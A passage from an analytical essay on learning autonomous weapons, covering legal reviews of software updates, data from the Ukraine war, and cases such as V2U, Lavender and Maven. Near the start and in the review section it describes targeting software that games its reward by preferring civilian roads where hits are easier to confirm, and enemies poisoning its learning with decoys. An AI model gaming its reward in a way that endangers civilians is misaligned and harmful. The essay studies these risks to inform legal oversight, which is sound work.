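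This gap also makes some errors last longer than others. If the software overrates a kind of attack, it keeps choosing it, and poor results eventually lower the estimate, but if it underrates one, it stops choosing it and gets no new results to correct the estimate. For example, a weapon with a kill probability of 0.6 against some new vehicle will fail to destroy it with either of its first two shots 16% of the time, and a system that gave up at that point would never learn that the weapon works.

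The pattern is reversed for civilian harm, and it is more worrying. The aircraft stay away from places where the estimate of harm is too high and return to places where it is too low, and a low estimate will rise only if someone reports the deaths.

Rewarding the software for confirmed hits also biases it toward targets whose destruction is easier to confirm. Suppose a weapon has an 80% chance of destroying a tank under trees, but other aircraft can confirm only 40% of those kills. Against a vehicle on an open road, where there are civilians, its chance is 50%, and the aircraft can confirm 90% of kills. The software earns an average of 0.32 confirmed hits per shot under the trees and 0.45 on the road, so it learns to prefer the road. Using the recogniser to confirm hits doesn't help much, because software that mistook a tractor for a tank before the strike may well report a burning tank afterwards.

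### Learning by trial

Reinforcement learning could in principle fill these gaps, because a system that learns this way tries actions whose results it can't yet predict. Hua gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself and soon played far better than people. Losing a practice game of Go harms nobody, but the equivalent for the aircraft would be attacking an unfamiliar vehicle to see what it was. If half of such vehicles are civilian, ten trials would hit about five of them. The army would still have a duty to verify the target first, and a duty under Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, even if the attack would teach it something for later strikes.

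Trial and error is easier to defend when the target's identity is not in doubt, as it would be if the aircraft tried different approach angles against confirmed tanks in an empty field. A simulator avoids the danger altogether, but its designers have to decide what tractors and decoys look like, which is what the aircraft were supposed to learn.

Hua nevertheless thinks learning weapons might comply with the law better if people controlled them less. Such weapons can process far more data than a person, and programmers may one day be able to give them the goal of minimising civilian harm. On this view, requiring a human to approve every attack could lead to more civilian deaths. The argument depends on the weapon learning from an accurate count of the harm it does. If 15 of 20 dead tractor drivers are wrongly recorded as soldiers, software that minimises recorded civilian deaths will not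 learn from those 15 deaths to avoid similar ones.

### Tyres on tanks

Enemies change their behaviour when they come under attack, so last month's footage may not show how their tanks look now. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a post by two US Army officers for the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes a scenario that lawyers and engineers discussed at a symposium in May 2025. The enemy puts tyres on its tanks, the sensors stop recognising the tanks, and the army has to update its software. The officers think the army must sometimes make such updates in hours rather than weeks or months, because the enemy will keep changing the disguise.

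A hurried update can put civilians at risk. Suppose the original software flags 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, and disguising military vehicles with the tyres cuts their detection rate to 40%. The update raises that rate to 85%, but it also makes the software flag farm trailers loaded with tyres, so 6% of civilian vehicles are now flagged. Near the front, where 1 vehicle in 10 is military, 84% of flagged vehicles were military before the tyres appeared, compared with 61% after the update. On the civilian road, where 1 in 200 is military, the share falls from 19% to about 7%. An engineer who tested the update only on disguised tanks would see the higher detection rate but miss the increase in false flags.

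Deception can also make civilian objects look military. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, mentions the possibility of altering a school bus so that software takes it for a military transport. An enemy who knew that the aircraft learned from their own strikes could also try to control what they learned, for example by putting out cheap decoys that burn like tanks. Each destroyed decoy would enter the record as a kill, and the recogniser would then classify similar decoys as tanks with more confidence.

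### Combat footage from Ukraine

In Ukraine, people are retraining recognition software on footage from the front. In *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine describes Avengers Labs, a platform that holds 5 million labelled frames of tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and drones. Most come from DELTA, Ukraine's battle management system, and the ministry keeps adding more. A detection system trained on these frames processes over 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's account, detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time.

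DroneXL (2026), a trade site, points out that nobody outside the system has audited these numbers. The 70% is also hard to interpret because calculating it requires knowing how many targets there were, and the best-hidden vehicles will be missing from that total. A detection rate also doesn't measure how many civilian vehicles the software flags.

Other organisations also supply footage. Glavcom's *Кадри з українських дронів навчають військовий ШІ у США* reports that Enabled Intelligence, a Virginia company, has added more than half a million hours of labelled drone video from Ukraine to its library. Authorised users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO countries can train AI on the video. The company's founder did not disclose its source. A second Ukrainian platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, serves more than 30 development teams according to Glavcom, and more than 100 companies according to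 *Development of interceptor drones*.

The developers who spoke to Euromaidan Press for *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) worry more about the quality of footage than the amount. The more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones in the air record many terabytes a day, but the footage is uneven and scattered across units and databases. A developer for the National Guard who goes by "Walrus" considers good data and labels far more important than a good model. The head of a German company working in Ukraine puts more trust in volume and credits his system's performance partly to training on millions of videos. Volume helps when labelling errors are random and tend to cancel out, but it doesn't help with the tractors, because most of their labels are wrong in the same direction.

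Ukraine has gradually let others use the data. It made the offer to its allies in March 2026, Germany agreed a partnership based on DELTA in April, and Britain became the first foreign partner inside Avengers Labs in August. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* that the British defence ministry is now inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it. A Ukrainian official explains in UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* that developers submit their training code to a secure platform, which runs it on the data without giving them the footage or letting them copy anything out.

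How fast these lessons get back to the front is much less clear. According to Livingstone, Ukraine delays releasing the data to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting, so outside developers train on somewhat outdated information about the enemy. C-UAS Hub's figure of six weeks is how often drone designs reportedly change, not how long a software update takes. The "hours" in the Lieber Institute post is an opinion about what an army needs. None of these accounts measures the time from a new recording to an updated drone.

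Some of the retrained software goes into weapons that resemble the six aircraft. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence names two common uses. In the first, an operator picks the target and the drone steers itself for the last part of the flight. In the second, an unmanned system enters a designated area, finds a target by itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The official quoted by UNITED24 Media maintains that the operator makes the final decision, but in the second use that can be true only if the mission logic includes a step that requests the operator's decision.

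### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This review is meant to happen before the weapon reaches the battlefield. Buchan notes that more than 170 states have joined the treaty, but fewer than 20 are known to carry out such reviews. The United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy rather than legal obligation.

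The treaty does not define "new". Buchan argues that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change, which reviewers have to judge case by case. Software that passively defends a state's own computer networks would become new if it were modified to pursue attackers into theirs, but a drone made lighter to save fuel would not. He therefore rejects the view, which he attributes to some states and scholars, that states must review AI weapons continuously throughout their service life. Australia's official guide, for instance, extends legal review of autonomous weapons to their use in service. US Army rules are closer to Buchan's position. According to the Lieber Institute post, soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion if they modify a weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects.

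These tests are easy to apply to some updates. Lowering the kill probability from 0.8 to 0.6 on good evidence would hardly make a new weapon, while letting the aircraft attack on weaker evidence of identity surely would. The update for tanks with tyres is much harder to classify, and the two officers ask when such retraining should require a new review but do not answer. The intended use is the same, since the aircraft still attack tanks. However, in the invented figures above, the update tripled the share of civilian vehicles that the software flags.

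It seems better to judge an update by how the weapon behaves than by what the engineers intended. If an aircraft learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank, it hits the same targets more reliably, and lawyers have little to reconsider. If it learns that it scores more hits by firing when tanks are close to houses, its goal is the same, but it creates a new danger to civilians that nobody has reviewed. The drawback is that people can't tell which kind of update they have until they test it, so even updates that turn out to need no legal review need some checking.

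Small updates can also add up. If each of 40 updates raises the share of civilian vehicles flagged by a tenth of a percentage point, a share that starts at 2% rises to 6%, even though no single update looks significant. Reviewers can catch this by comparing each version with the last one they approved instead of the one just before it.

Buchan sees reviews partly as advice to commanders. He imagines an armed unmanned vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed on stable ground in good weather, and much less accurately at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of suitable conditions. If the vehicle's recogniser then changes, the checklist describes the old version, and a commander who follows it may still send the vehicle somewhere it performs badly. Buchan also warns that a good test record without a technical explanation may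 be "more luck than judgement". That matters more for a weapon that learns, because nobody can say which changes would make it perform worse.

### Freezing, limiting or reviewing again

The simplest way to keep a review valid is to freeze the model, so that the aircraft make only state updates until people install a new version. The weapon in use is then the one that reviewers approved. But a disguise that fools the model keeps working until the next version is ready, and tanks that get through in the meantime kill soldiers. Freezing also preserves any mistakes the recogniser already makes.

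Alternatively, reviewers can approve limits within which the weapon may change. This works well for single numbers. Reviewers could allow any kill probability between 0.4 and 0.9, for example, after testing how the aircraft behave across that range. But with ten adjustable numbers, testing every combination of highest and lowest values takes 1,024 runs. The approach doesn't work for a neural network, because a small change to its internal settings can greatly change how it scores a particular vehicle. Reviewers have to limit the aircraft's actions instead, through a separate check that learning can't alter, such as a fixed ban on attacks within a certain distance of the road.

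Reviewers could also let thresholds become stricter but never looser, though an enemy could exploit this rule by staging incidents that train the aircraft to ignore a type of vehicle. It also isn't always obvious which change is more cautious. For example, lowering the kill probability looks modest but puts more explosive beside the road.

The remaining option is to let the model change and review it after each change. For the US Army this would be slow, because a single office at headquarters has to review every substantial modification. The Lieber Institute post suggests having lawyers in the units do a first review, letting regional commands approve changes to systems that headquarters has already reviewed, and using AI to sort the urgent cases. Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field would have the technical knowledge to judge complex AI, or access to experts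 who have it. If he is right, moving the review closer to the front would make it faster but less thorough.

Testing is also slow because it takes many examples. If engineers show the software 150 different civilian vehicles and it flags none, they can be about 95% confident that it flags fewer than 2% of them. That is not nearly good enough for the civilian road, where the rate has to be about 0.05% for nine flags in ten to be correct. Confirming that rate takes more than 5,600 civilian vehicles without one wrong flag. An army could run such a test in minutes if it had the pictures, but the Ukrainian ministry lists only enemy targets when it describes what its archive covers.

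Repeated review has a further problem if the aircraft learn by themselves, because they change between reviews. Each review would have to cover what the aircraft do now and anything they could reasonably learn before the next one. That is possible only if something limits how far they can change, so repeated reviews do not replace limits.

There is a good case for freezing everything on the six aircraft except perhaps the kill probability. Six weapons produce at most six results in two hours, enough to suggest that a warhead is underperforming but far too few to train a recogniser to tell a tank covered in tyres from a trailer full of them. In-service learning would be more useful to a force of hundreds of aircraft in a long campaign, but people would have time to check only a small share of the thousands of results before the software learned from the rest.

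## How much of this weapons in use already do

Some weapons in service can already find a target, attack it and check the result without human help, but the best-documented example is a gun that defends ships. As of December 2026, no public evidence shows any weapon making its own proportionality calculation or learning during a mission. The software that reportedly comes closest to weighing civilian harm only advises the people who order the strikes.

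The table compares five kinds of system with the steps the six aircraft would carry out. The entries for the Russian drones are based on Ukrainian accounts, and those for the Israeli software mostly on press reports that Israel disputes.

| Step | Phalanx | Ukrainian final-phase guidance | Russian V2U and Zaporizhzhia drone | Gospel and Lavender | Maven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar | Operator, sometimes prompted by software | Software, in an area people chose | Software | Software and analysts |
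| Identify | Software, from speed and course | Operator | Software | Software, with an officer's check | Software, with an officer's check |
| Weigh harm | Crew, before switching to automatic | Operator | People before launch, if anyone | Software estimates deaths, people set limits | People; the software's part is not public |
| Allocate | Software | People | People, before launch | People | Software proposes, people decide |
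| Attack | Gun, by itself | Drone, on the operator's target | Drone, by itself | Armed forces, on an officer's order | Armed forces, on an officer's order |
| Assess | Radar | People | No known means on board | People | Software and people |
| Learn | No evidence of in-service learning | People retrain it between missions | No evidence of in-service learning | No evidence of in-service learning | No evidence of in-service learning |

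### A gun that runs the whole loop

The US Navy has used Phalanx, a 20 mm gun with its own radars and computer, since 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. According to the Navy's public fact file, Phalanx automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Its software checks whether an object is approaching, whether the object's speed is within set limits and whether it could hit the ship. While the gun fires, the radar tracks both the target and the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between them. Once the target no longer poses a threat, the gun can turn to the next one.

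Phalanx measures the results of its own shots within seconds and corrects its aim. This is only a state update, because it changes where the gun points but leaves the system's tests for a threat unchanged.

Those tests are crude, but they work at sea because very few civilian objects fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Anything that does is probably a threat. The gun does not estimate civilian harm. Its crew make that judgement when they decide whether to switch on the automatic mode, and they can switch it off.

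Even at sea, the Phalanx gun can fire at the wrong thing. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to decoy an Iraqi missile. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Testing an object's speed and course doesn't reveal whether a friendly ship is behind it. The six aircraft would constantly face the same problem, but with a road behind the target instead of a ship.

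### Ukrainian drones that finish the attack

Most of the AI in Ukrainian attack drones controls only the final approach. A pilot finds and selects a target on the video feed, and the drone then steers itself into it. This helps because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. Amy McAuliffe, a weapons technology expert, describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link, and a guidance package that covers the last 500 metres.

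At 100 km/h, a drone flies 500 metres in 18 seconds. A bus can arrive in that time, and the pilot cannot call off the attack without a link. But the pilot's judgement is only seconds old at impact, whereas the commander of the six aircraft could be relying on a judgement she made two hours earlier.

The pilot's choice of target may also depend on software. Someone quoted by Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe, describes AI that draws a box around a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not have seen. The pilot still selects the target, but from what the software has marked.

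There is less evidence for claims that Ukrainian drones have selected targets entirely by themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier, in which a drone maker sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. They reportedly killed two Russian soldiers. The June article says the maker confirmed this, but a later piece in Small Wars Journal (2026) traces the claim to one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. McAuliffe adds that the drones were reportedly pre-programmed, which makes it unclear how much of the target selection they did themselves.

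If Kokhanovskyy's account is right, the tested system was very different from the one with the six aircraft. Software set to destroy everything it encounters doesn't have to distinguish a soldier from a farmer, so civilian safety depended on no civilians being in the area.

The evidence from Crimea comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who said shortly after his removal as defence minister that Ukraine had tested AI systems there that select targets independently. Meduza (2026), a Russian news site in exile, reports no known deaths from those attacks, and McAuliffe notes that the drone is not in mass production. Makers also advertise fully autonomous versions, but advertisements are weak evidence of what a drone does in combat.

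### Russia's V2U

The Russian V2U is probably the closest match to one of the six aircraft. McAuliffe writes that Russia fielded it in early 2025 and that it can select and attack targets after launch. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports what Ukraine's Defence Intelligence found when it took recovered drones apart. The V2U carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer that can run image recognition in flight. It navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored photographs of the ground, so it can stay on course when jamming blocks satellite navigation. According to McAuliffe, versions from late 2025 had no equipment for communicating with an operator.

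The missing equipment is good evidence that nobody could approve or stop an attack by those later versions. It does not show who selected the target, because a drone without antennas might be following a programmed route, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out.

The onboard computer also doesn't show whether the drone or a person selects the target, because the same kind of hardware can be used in both cases. Investigators need the software to tell. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson in a Geran-2, a larger Russian attack drone, and believed it could support target recognition and guidance at the end of the flight. McAuliffe says that some Gerans guide themselves only after a person has selected the target.

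Ukrainian Major General Vladyslav Klochkov makes a bolder claim about another drone, the MS001, which he says "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands". Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* adds that it "dynamically weighs targets". That could mean the drone estimates gain and harm, as the six aircraft do, or only that it ranks the objects in view by how well they match its target profile.

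### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, Russian drones attacked petrol stations in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Irtafax reported that the regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, announced the first injuries that morning. RBC-Ukraine later reported two dead and nine wounded, and the death toll eventually reached three. The official statements that Irtafax carried that day do not mention AI.

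That claim came seven weeks later, in a New York Times report by Kramer (2026), *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Kramer interviewed drone experts and Ukrainian commanders, and used the findings of the forensic team that examined the wreckage. On their account, operators programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, and near the station its software chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone crashed into a wall as it approached and exploded.

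Besides the missing antennas, the investigators had evidence from the drone's Nvidia computer, which was unencrypted. They could see the stored terrain images and examine code that, they said, showed which objects the drone had been trained to attack. The published accounts of the V2U lack this kind of evidence.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this account. Times reporters saw two other Russian drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers inside were its own. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The description of the code comes from officials on one side of the war. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research institute, considers the computer the best proof that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. According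 to Rzeczpospolita, she says the strike would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings hold up. Other reports, such as The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), repeat the Times account and so do not corroborate it.

There is therefore good evidence that Russia is flying drones with the hardware for choosing targets. It is plausible that this drone chose its own final strike point, but that claim relies on the word of Ukrainian investigators.

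The drone was less clearly an autonomous weapon than the headline suggests. McAuliffe describes it as partially autonomous. If the operators targeted the petrol station, the software chose only where to hit it, and American policy might class the drone as semi-autonomous. If they sent the drone to look for any propane tank near the station, the software selected the target.

The deaths are also weak evidence about whether software selects targets worse than people do. Operators sent an explosive drone to a petrol station in a city, and a drone flying to fixed coordinates could have killed the same three people. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming at pumps and propane tanks in these tests. Better target recognition would have made such a drone more likely to hit a propane tank, with civilians still nearby.

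The drone was one of about six, and Meduza reports that none of them was transmitting radio signals. If so, they could not divide up targets by radio. A drone that explodes on impact also cannot report what it hit. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, describes the weapon as a "preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality". On that description, its training ended before launch, so it did not learn from the strike.

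### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military's Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems. Gospel recommends buildings to attack, and Lavender reportedly scores people on how likely they are to be militants. Much of the public account comes from Yuval Abraham's articles in the magazine +972, *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) and *Lavender* (2024), which rely on anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

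According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war in Gaza. They believed it was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked if that rate held for the whole list. Officers still spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man. That check would catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a male civilian with the same name as a militant.

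The officers also said that the limit on civilian deaths rose with the target's rank, from 15 or 20 for a junior militant to sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians per strike. These limits work like Zając's price tags, but the reported figure for a single junior fighter is at least 15 times what Schmitt and Thurnher had in mind for a tank.

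Software also estimated how many people were in a house, for comparison with the limit. According to Abraham, it took the number who lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. But families tend to leave or stay together. In the same neighbourhood, an apartment block that used to hold 30 people would count as 15, within a limit of 20, even if all 30 were still at home.

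The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement The Guardian published in April 2024, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected advantage and civilian harm of each strike. It later acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack of October 2023, but said its forces followed the law.

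The two descriptions of Lavender are partly compatible, because a database that combines sources could still produce a ranking. The disagreement about review is sharper, and describing the required procedure cannot resolve it, because the officers are complaining about what happened in practice. Records of how long each review took would help, but the military has not published them.

If the officers are right, this is the closest that software is known to have come to weighing civilian harm in an attack. But people set the limits and gave the orders, and comparing an estimate with a fixed limit is not a full proportionality judgement.

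### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, covers more of the loop than the Israeli systems reportedly do. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Maven turned an observed threat into a target, weighed the available weapons and gave a commander options. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026), relaying The Washington Post, reports that before the war with Iran, Maven proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. It also analyses the results of strikes. These details come from anonymous people familiar with the programme, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war.

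CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, and that this was ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 personnel were using the system by September.

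A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but officers could spend longer than that reviewing each one, because planners had prepared targets before the war and many officers can work at once. If each of 400 targets a day needed an hour of one officer's time, 50 officers on eight-hour shifts could review them all. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time for review "exceedingly small" but gives no figure. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, says humans always make the final decisions on what to shoot, though according to DefenseScoop he did not name the AI systems in use. Without review times like those reported for Lavender, outsiders cannot tell how closely officers examined Maven's recommendations.

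The most serious known mistake of the war came on its first day, when a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor cites media reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. But the Pentagon has not released its investigation, so there is no public proof that Maven proposed the school as a target. If the intelligence was out of date, a careful officer relying on it might have made the same mistake.

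An older strike shows more clearly how Maven's output can lead to civilian deaths. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to reconstruct an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two farm workers died, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. The detection was correct, but the vehicle was wrongly treated as a threat, a decision Shabibi's account attributes to the commander. The military rejected Barakat's claim of civilian harm and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review, so a system that learned from official records could count such a strike as a success.

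Shabibi found that civilian harm increased when the US military introduced AI to its targeting in Somalia. This does not establish that Maven caused the increase, because the number of strikes Maven assisted is still secret. Airwars identifies a rare case in which officials linked Maven to particular strikes. In February 2024, a US Central Command official told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify targets for recent strikes in Iraq and Syria. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty there, but up to three people were killed, according to local reports.

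Maven's speed also does not guarantee military advantage. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that US forces had mostly exhausted their target list in Iran, yet Iran was still attacking American forces and shipping in November. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the number of targets struck with progress towards victory. An allocator that assigns a value to each target separately could have the same flaw.

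Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. Maven reportedly analyzes strikes to help determine whether an operation worked. It is not public whether Maven also checks for civilian deaths, and Lewis says militaries rarely ask for AI tools that help prevent civilian harm.

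## Legal duties that continue after launch

When the commander activates the six aircraft, she knows what kind of target they will attack, but not which vehicles, where, or who will be nearby. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires her to verify targets and assess the harm of attacking them. Lawyers disagree about whether she can finish this before launch, when nobody has found the vehicles yet. If she can't, a person or the software has to finish it during the flight. That affects what the aircraft must be able to sense, whether they need a radio link, and how long her order remains valid.

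### A duty about a particular object

Verification comes first, because the other duties depend on it. Sari reads it as a duty to verify the particular object to be attacked, not just its type. A lawyer at headquarters can establish that rocket launchers are lawful targets, but that does not show whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. In the case over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges also looked for evidence about the particular target. They found no credible intelligence that it was military, and a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough.

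Attackers must do everything feasible, but they do not have to guarantee a result. One draft of the treaty would have required them to "ensure" that their targets were military, and states rejected that wording as unrealistic.

States also differ on how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. Sari reports that Norway's manual allows an attack if this is more likely than not, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". In the earlier example, the software's flags would meet Norway's standard near the front, where 84% were right, but not on the civilian road, where only 19% were. Sari thinks the required certainty should depend on the military advantage and the danger of a mistake. Software needs a fixed minimum instead, because a sliding standard could again let a target's value make up for poor identification.

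Nobody can estimate the harm from striking an unknown vehicle in an unknown place. Sari therefore argues that the proportionality rule applies only once someone or something has chosen the actual target. He takes the same view of the duty to pick the least harmful of several similar targets. If the aircraft choose the target, both duties also arise after activation.

### Judging every strike before activation

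The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful, because the rules presuppose human judgement about a particular situation. Machines may do technical tasks, but people must judge whether those tasks are enough to make the attack lawful. Since nobody intervenes between activation and strike, the ICRC concludes that people must make all these judgements before activation.

The commander cannot assess a particular strike at that point, so she must consider whatever might trigger a strike anywhere in the square during the two hours, and allow for changes she could reasonably foresee. If tractors on a farm in one corner might match the target profile, she cannot lawfully activate the aircraft for the whole square. She could exclude that corner, shorten the mission or narrow the profile.

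The task grows quickly with the size of the mission. If she divides the square into 100 blocks and the two hours into eight quarter-hours, and considers three kinds of vehicle, she has 2,400 combinations to assess. Halving both the area and the time leaves 600. Staff can treat many of these alike, such as those covering empty fields, but a single busy crossroads can rule out the plan. The ICRC thinks the assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets, area and time, which it wants a treaty to impose.

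SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, calls the view of the law behind this position human-centric. This view holds that states wrote the rules for people to apply, so people must do the deliberating that the rules require, even if a machine would reach the same answers as a careful commander.

### Four parts of verification

Sari divides verification into four parts to argue that nobody can complete it when a weapon is activated. The attacker must gather information, judge how reliable it is, decide whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be hit is the one they assessed. Sari calls this last part individuation.

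In ordinary targeting, headquarters staff do most of the first three parts using a file on the target, and the crew do the last, sometimes weeks later. Several national manuals require staff to keep approved targets under review in the meantime. The British manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a lawful target once the unit moves elsewhere.

The commander of the six aircraft has only a general description of tanks, so she cannot single out a particular tank at activation. Sari argues that if only people may make the legal assessments, and nobody can make the last one before activation, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful. Some lawyers accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not, so Sari thinks the ICRC has to give up the claim that machines may never make such assessments.

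The ICRC could reply that a commander can make a judgement about many objects at once. She may know that anything transmitting a certain signal in a certain area is an enemy radar, and that the weapon detects this signal reliably. She has then judged the status of every object the weapon could hit, and the weapon only has to match what it detects to that signal, which is a technical task. Sari denies that matching is only technical, because it includes gathering information and judging its reliability, which the law requires. The ICRC's reply seems enough to avoid the conclusion that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. But it works only where the matching is reliable, because a recogniser that mistakes tractors for tanks does not give the commander the knowledge she needs.

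Sari also points out that Article 57 specifies who has the duty but not what tools they may use. He thinks software can follow the rule that doubtful targets count as civilian by holding fire when its confidence is below a set level. But he would still require people to verify a target if they could feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine, other things being equal. In his view, a machine may do all four parts only if it can verify targets well enough and the military benefit of relying on it outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

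### A radar hunter and an image matcher

Sari compares two weapon types, modelled on the Israeli Harpy and SPICE-250, to show how people and machines could divide the work. The Harpy is a drone that circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on the source of any that match its library of enemy radars. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets by comparing its camera image with features it learned beforehand.

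In standard use, an operator assigns each SPICE-250 weapon a particular target. Sari imagines a more autonomous version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks those it finds and divides its attack among them.

| Part of verification | Radar hunter | Image matcher |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | People build the signal library, and the weapon listens for signals | People build the target profiles, and the weapon searches with its camera |
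| Judge reliability | People set the required match, and the weapon applies it | People set the required match, and the weapon applies it to learned features |
| Classify in law | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own profiles |
| Single out the target | Weapon, from the radar signal | Weapon, from appearance, tracking the object until impact |

The radar hunter has the easier task because the signal it detects is the feature that defines the target category. The image matcher relies on shapes and textures that military vehicles usually have but that can also appear on other things. It also has to keep track of the right object between finding it and hitting it. If two vehicles pass behind a barn and only one comes out, it may follow the wrong one. The six aircraft are much more like the image matcher. If they also changed their own target profile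 in flight, Sari's distinction between applying the commander's legal classification and making a new one would become less clear.

Verifying the target does not settle whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. A weapon that senses only radar signals cannot detect a family living next to the antenna. Sari gives three ways to deal with harm that nobody can assess until the weapon has chosen a target. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person to judge, which slows the attack. It can make the judgement itself, which he thinks current AI cannot do well enough. Or it can break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it much less useful. Even then, civilian objects such as barns and power lines are harder to avoid than people.

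The commander's preset limit on civilian harm combines her judgement before launch with the software's later estimate. Daniele Amoroso, a lawyer whom Sari cites, accepts proportionality judgements made at the planning stage only for weapons that do not loiter and that attack planned targets. The six aircraft do not meet these conditions because they loiter and attack targets that were not planned in advance.

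### Which weapons each position allows

Both positions would allow a radar-hunting weapon to operate over an empty stretch of desert, because the commander can assess every possible strike in advance and the weapon can reliably single out its target.

The ICRC and Sari differ over a future weapon that could judge whether a requisitioned lorry was carrying troops, or whether a strike's harm was excessive. The ICRC would forbid an army to leave these judgements to the weapon, however accurate it was. Sari would allow it if the weapon met the standard the law sets for people. He accepts that no current system can meet that standard for proportionality, so for now the disagreement has little effect on which weapons an army may use.

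A less obvious case is a radar-hunting weapon used near a village. Suppose the commander has good evidence that a strike on any radar in the area would cause little civilian harm compared with its military advantage. On the ICRC's reading of present law, she could in principle assess all the possible strikes before activating the weapon, although the ICRC wants new rules to keep such weapons away from civilians altogether. If Sari is right that the proportionality rule applies only once the weapon has chosen its target, her assessment comes too early. Someone would have to assess the harm after the target is chosen, but neither the weapon nor anyone at headquarters could do so. Sari's reading could therefore be stricter than the ICRC's for weapons that cannot sense civilians, though he does not draw this conclusion himself.

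The six aircraft would be hard to justify under either position. The ICRC would object because civilian vehicles on the road could trigger strikes. Sari would compare the software's accuracy with that of a person watching the same video, and would conclude that the law requires the person to be involved if that person did better and could keep up.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

Article 57(2)(b) requires that an attack be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the attack would violate distinction or proportionality. According to a 1973 commentary on the draft treaty, which Sari cites, those who launch an attack have duties of their own because earlier observations may have been partly wrong and circumstances may have changed since the planning.

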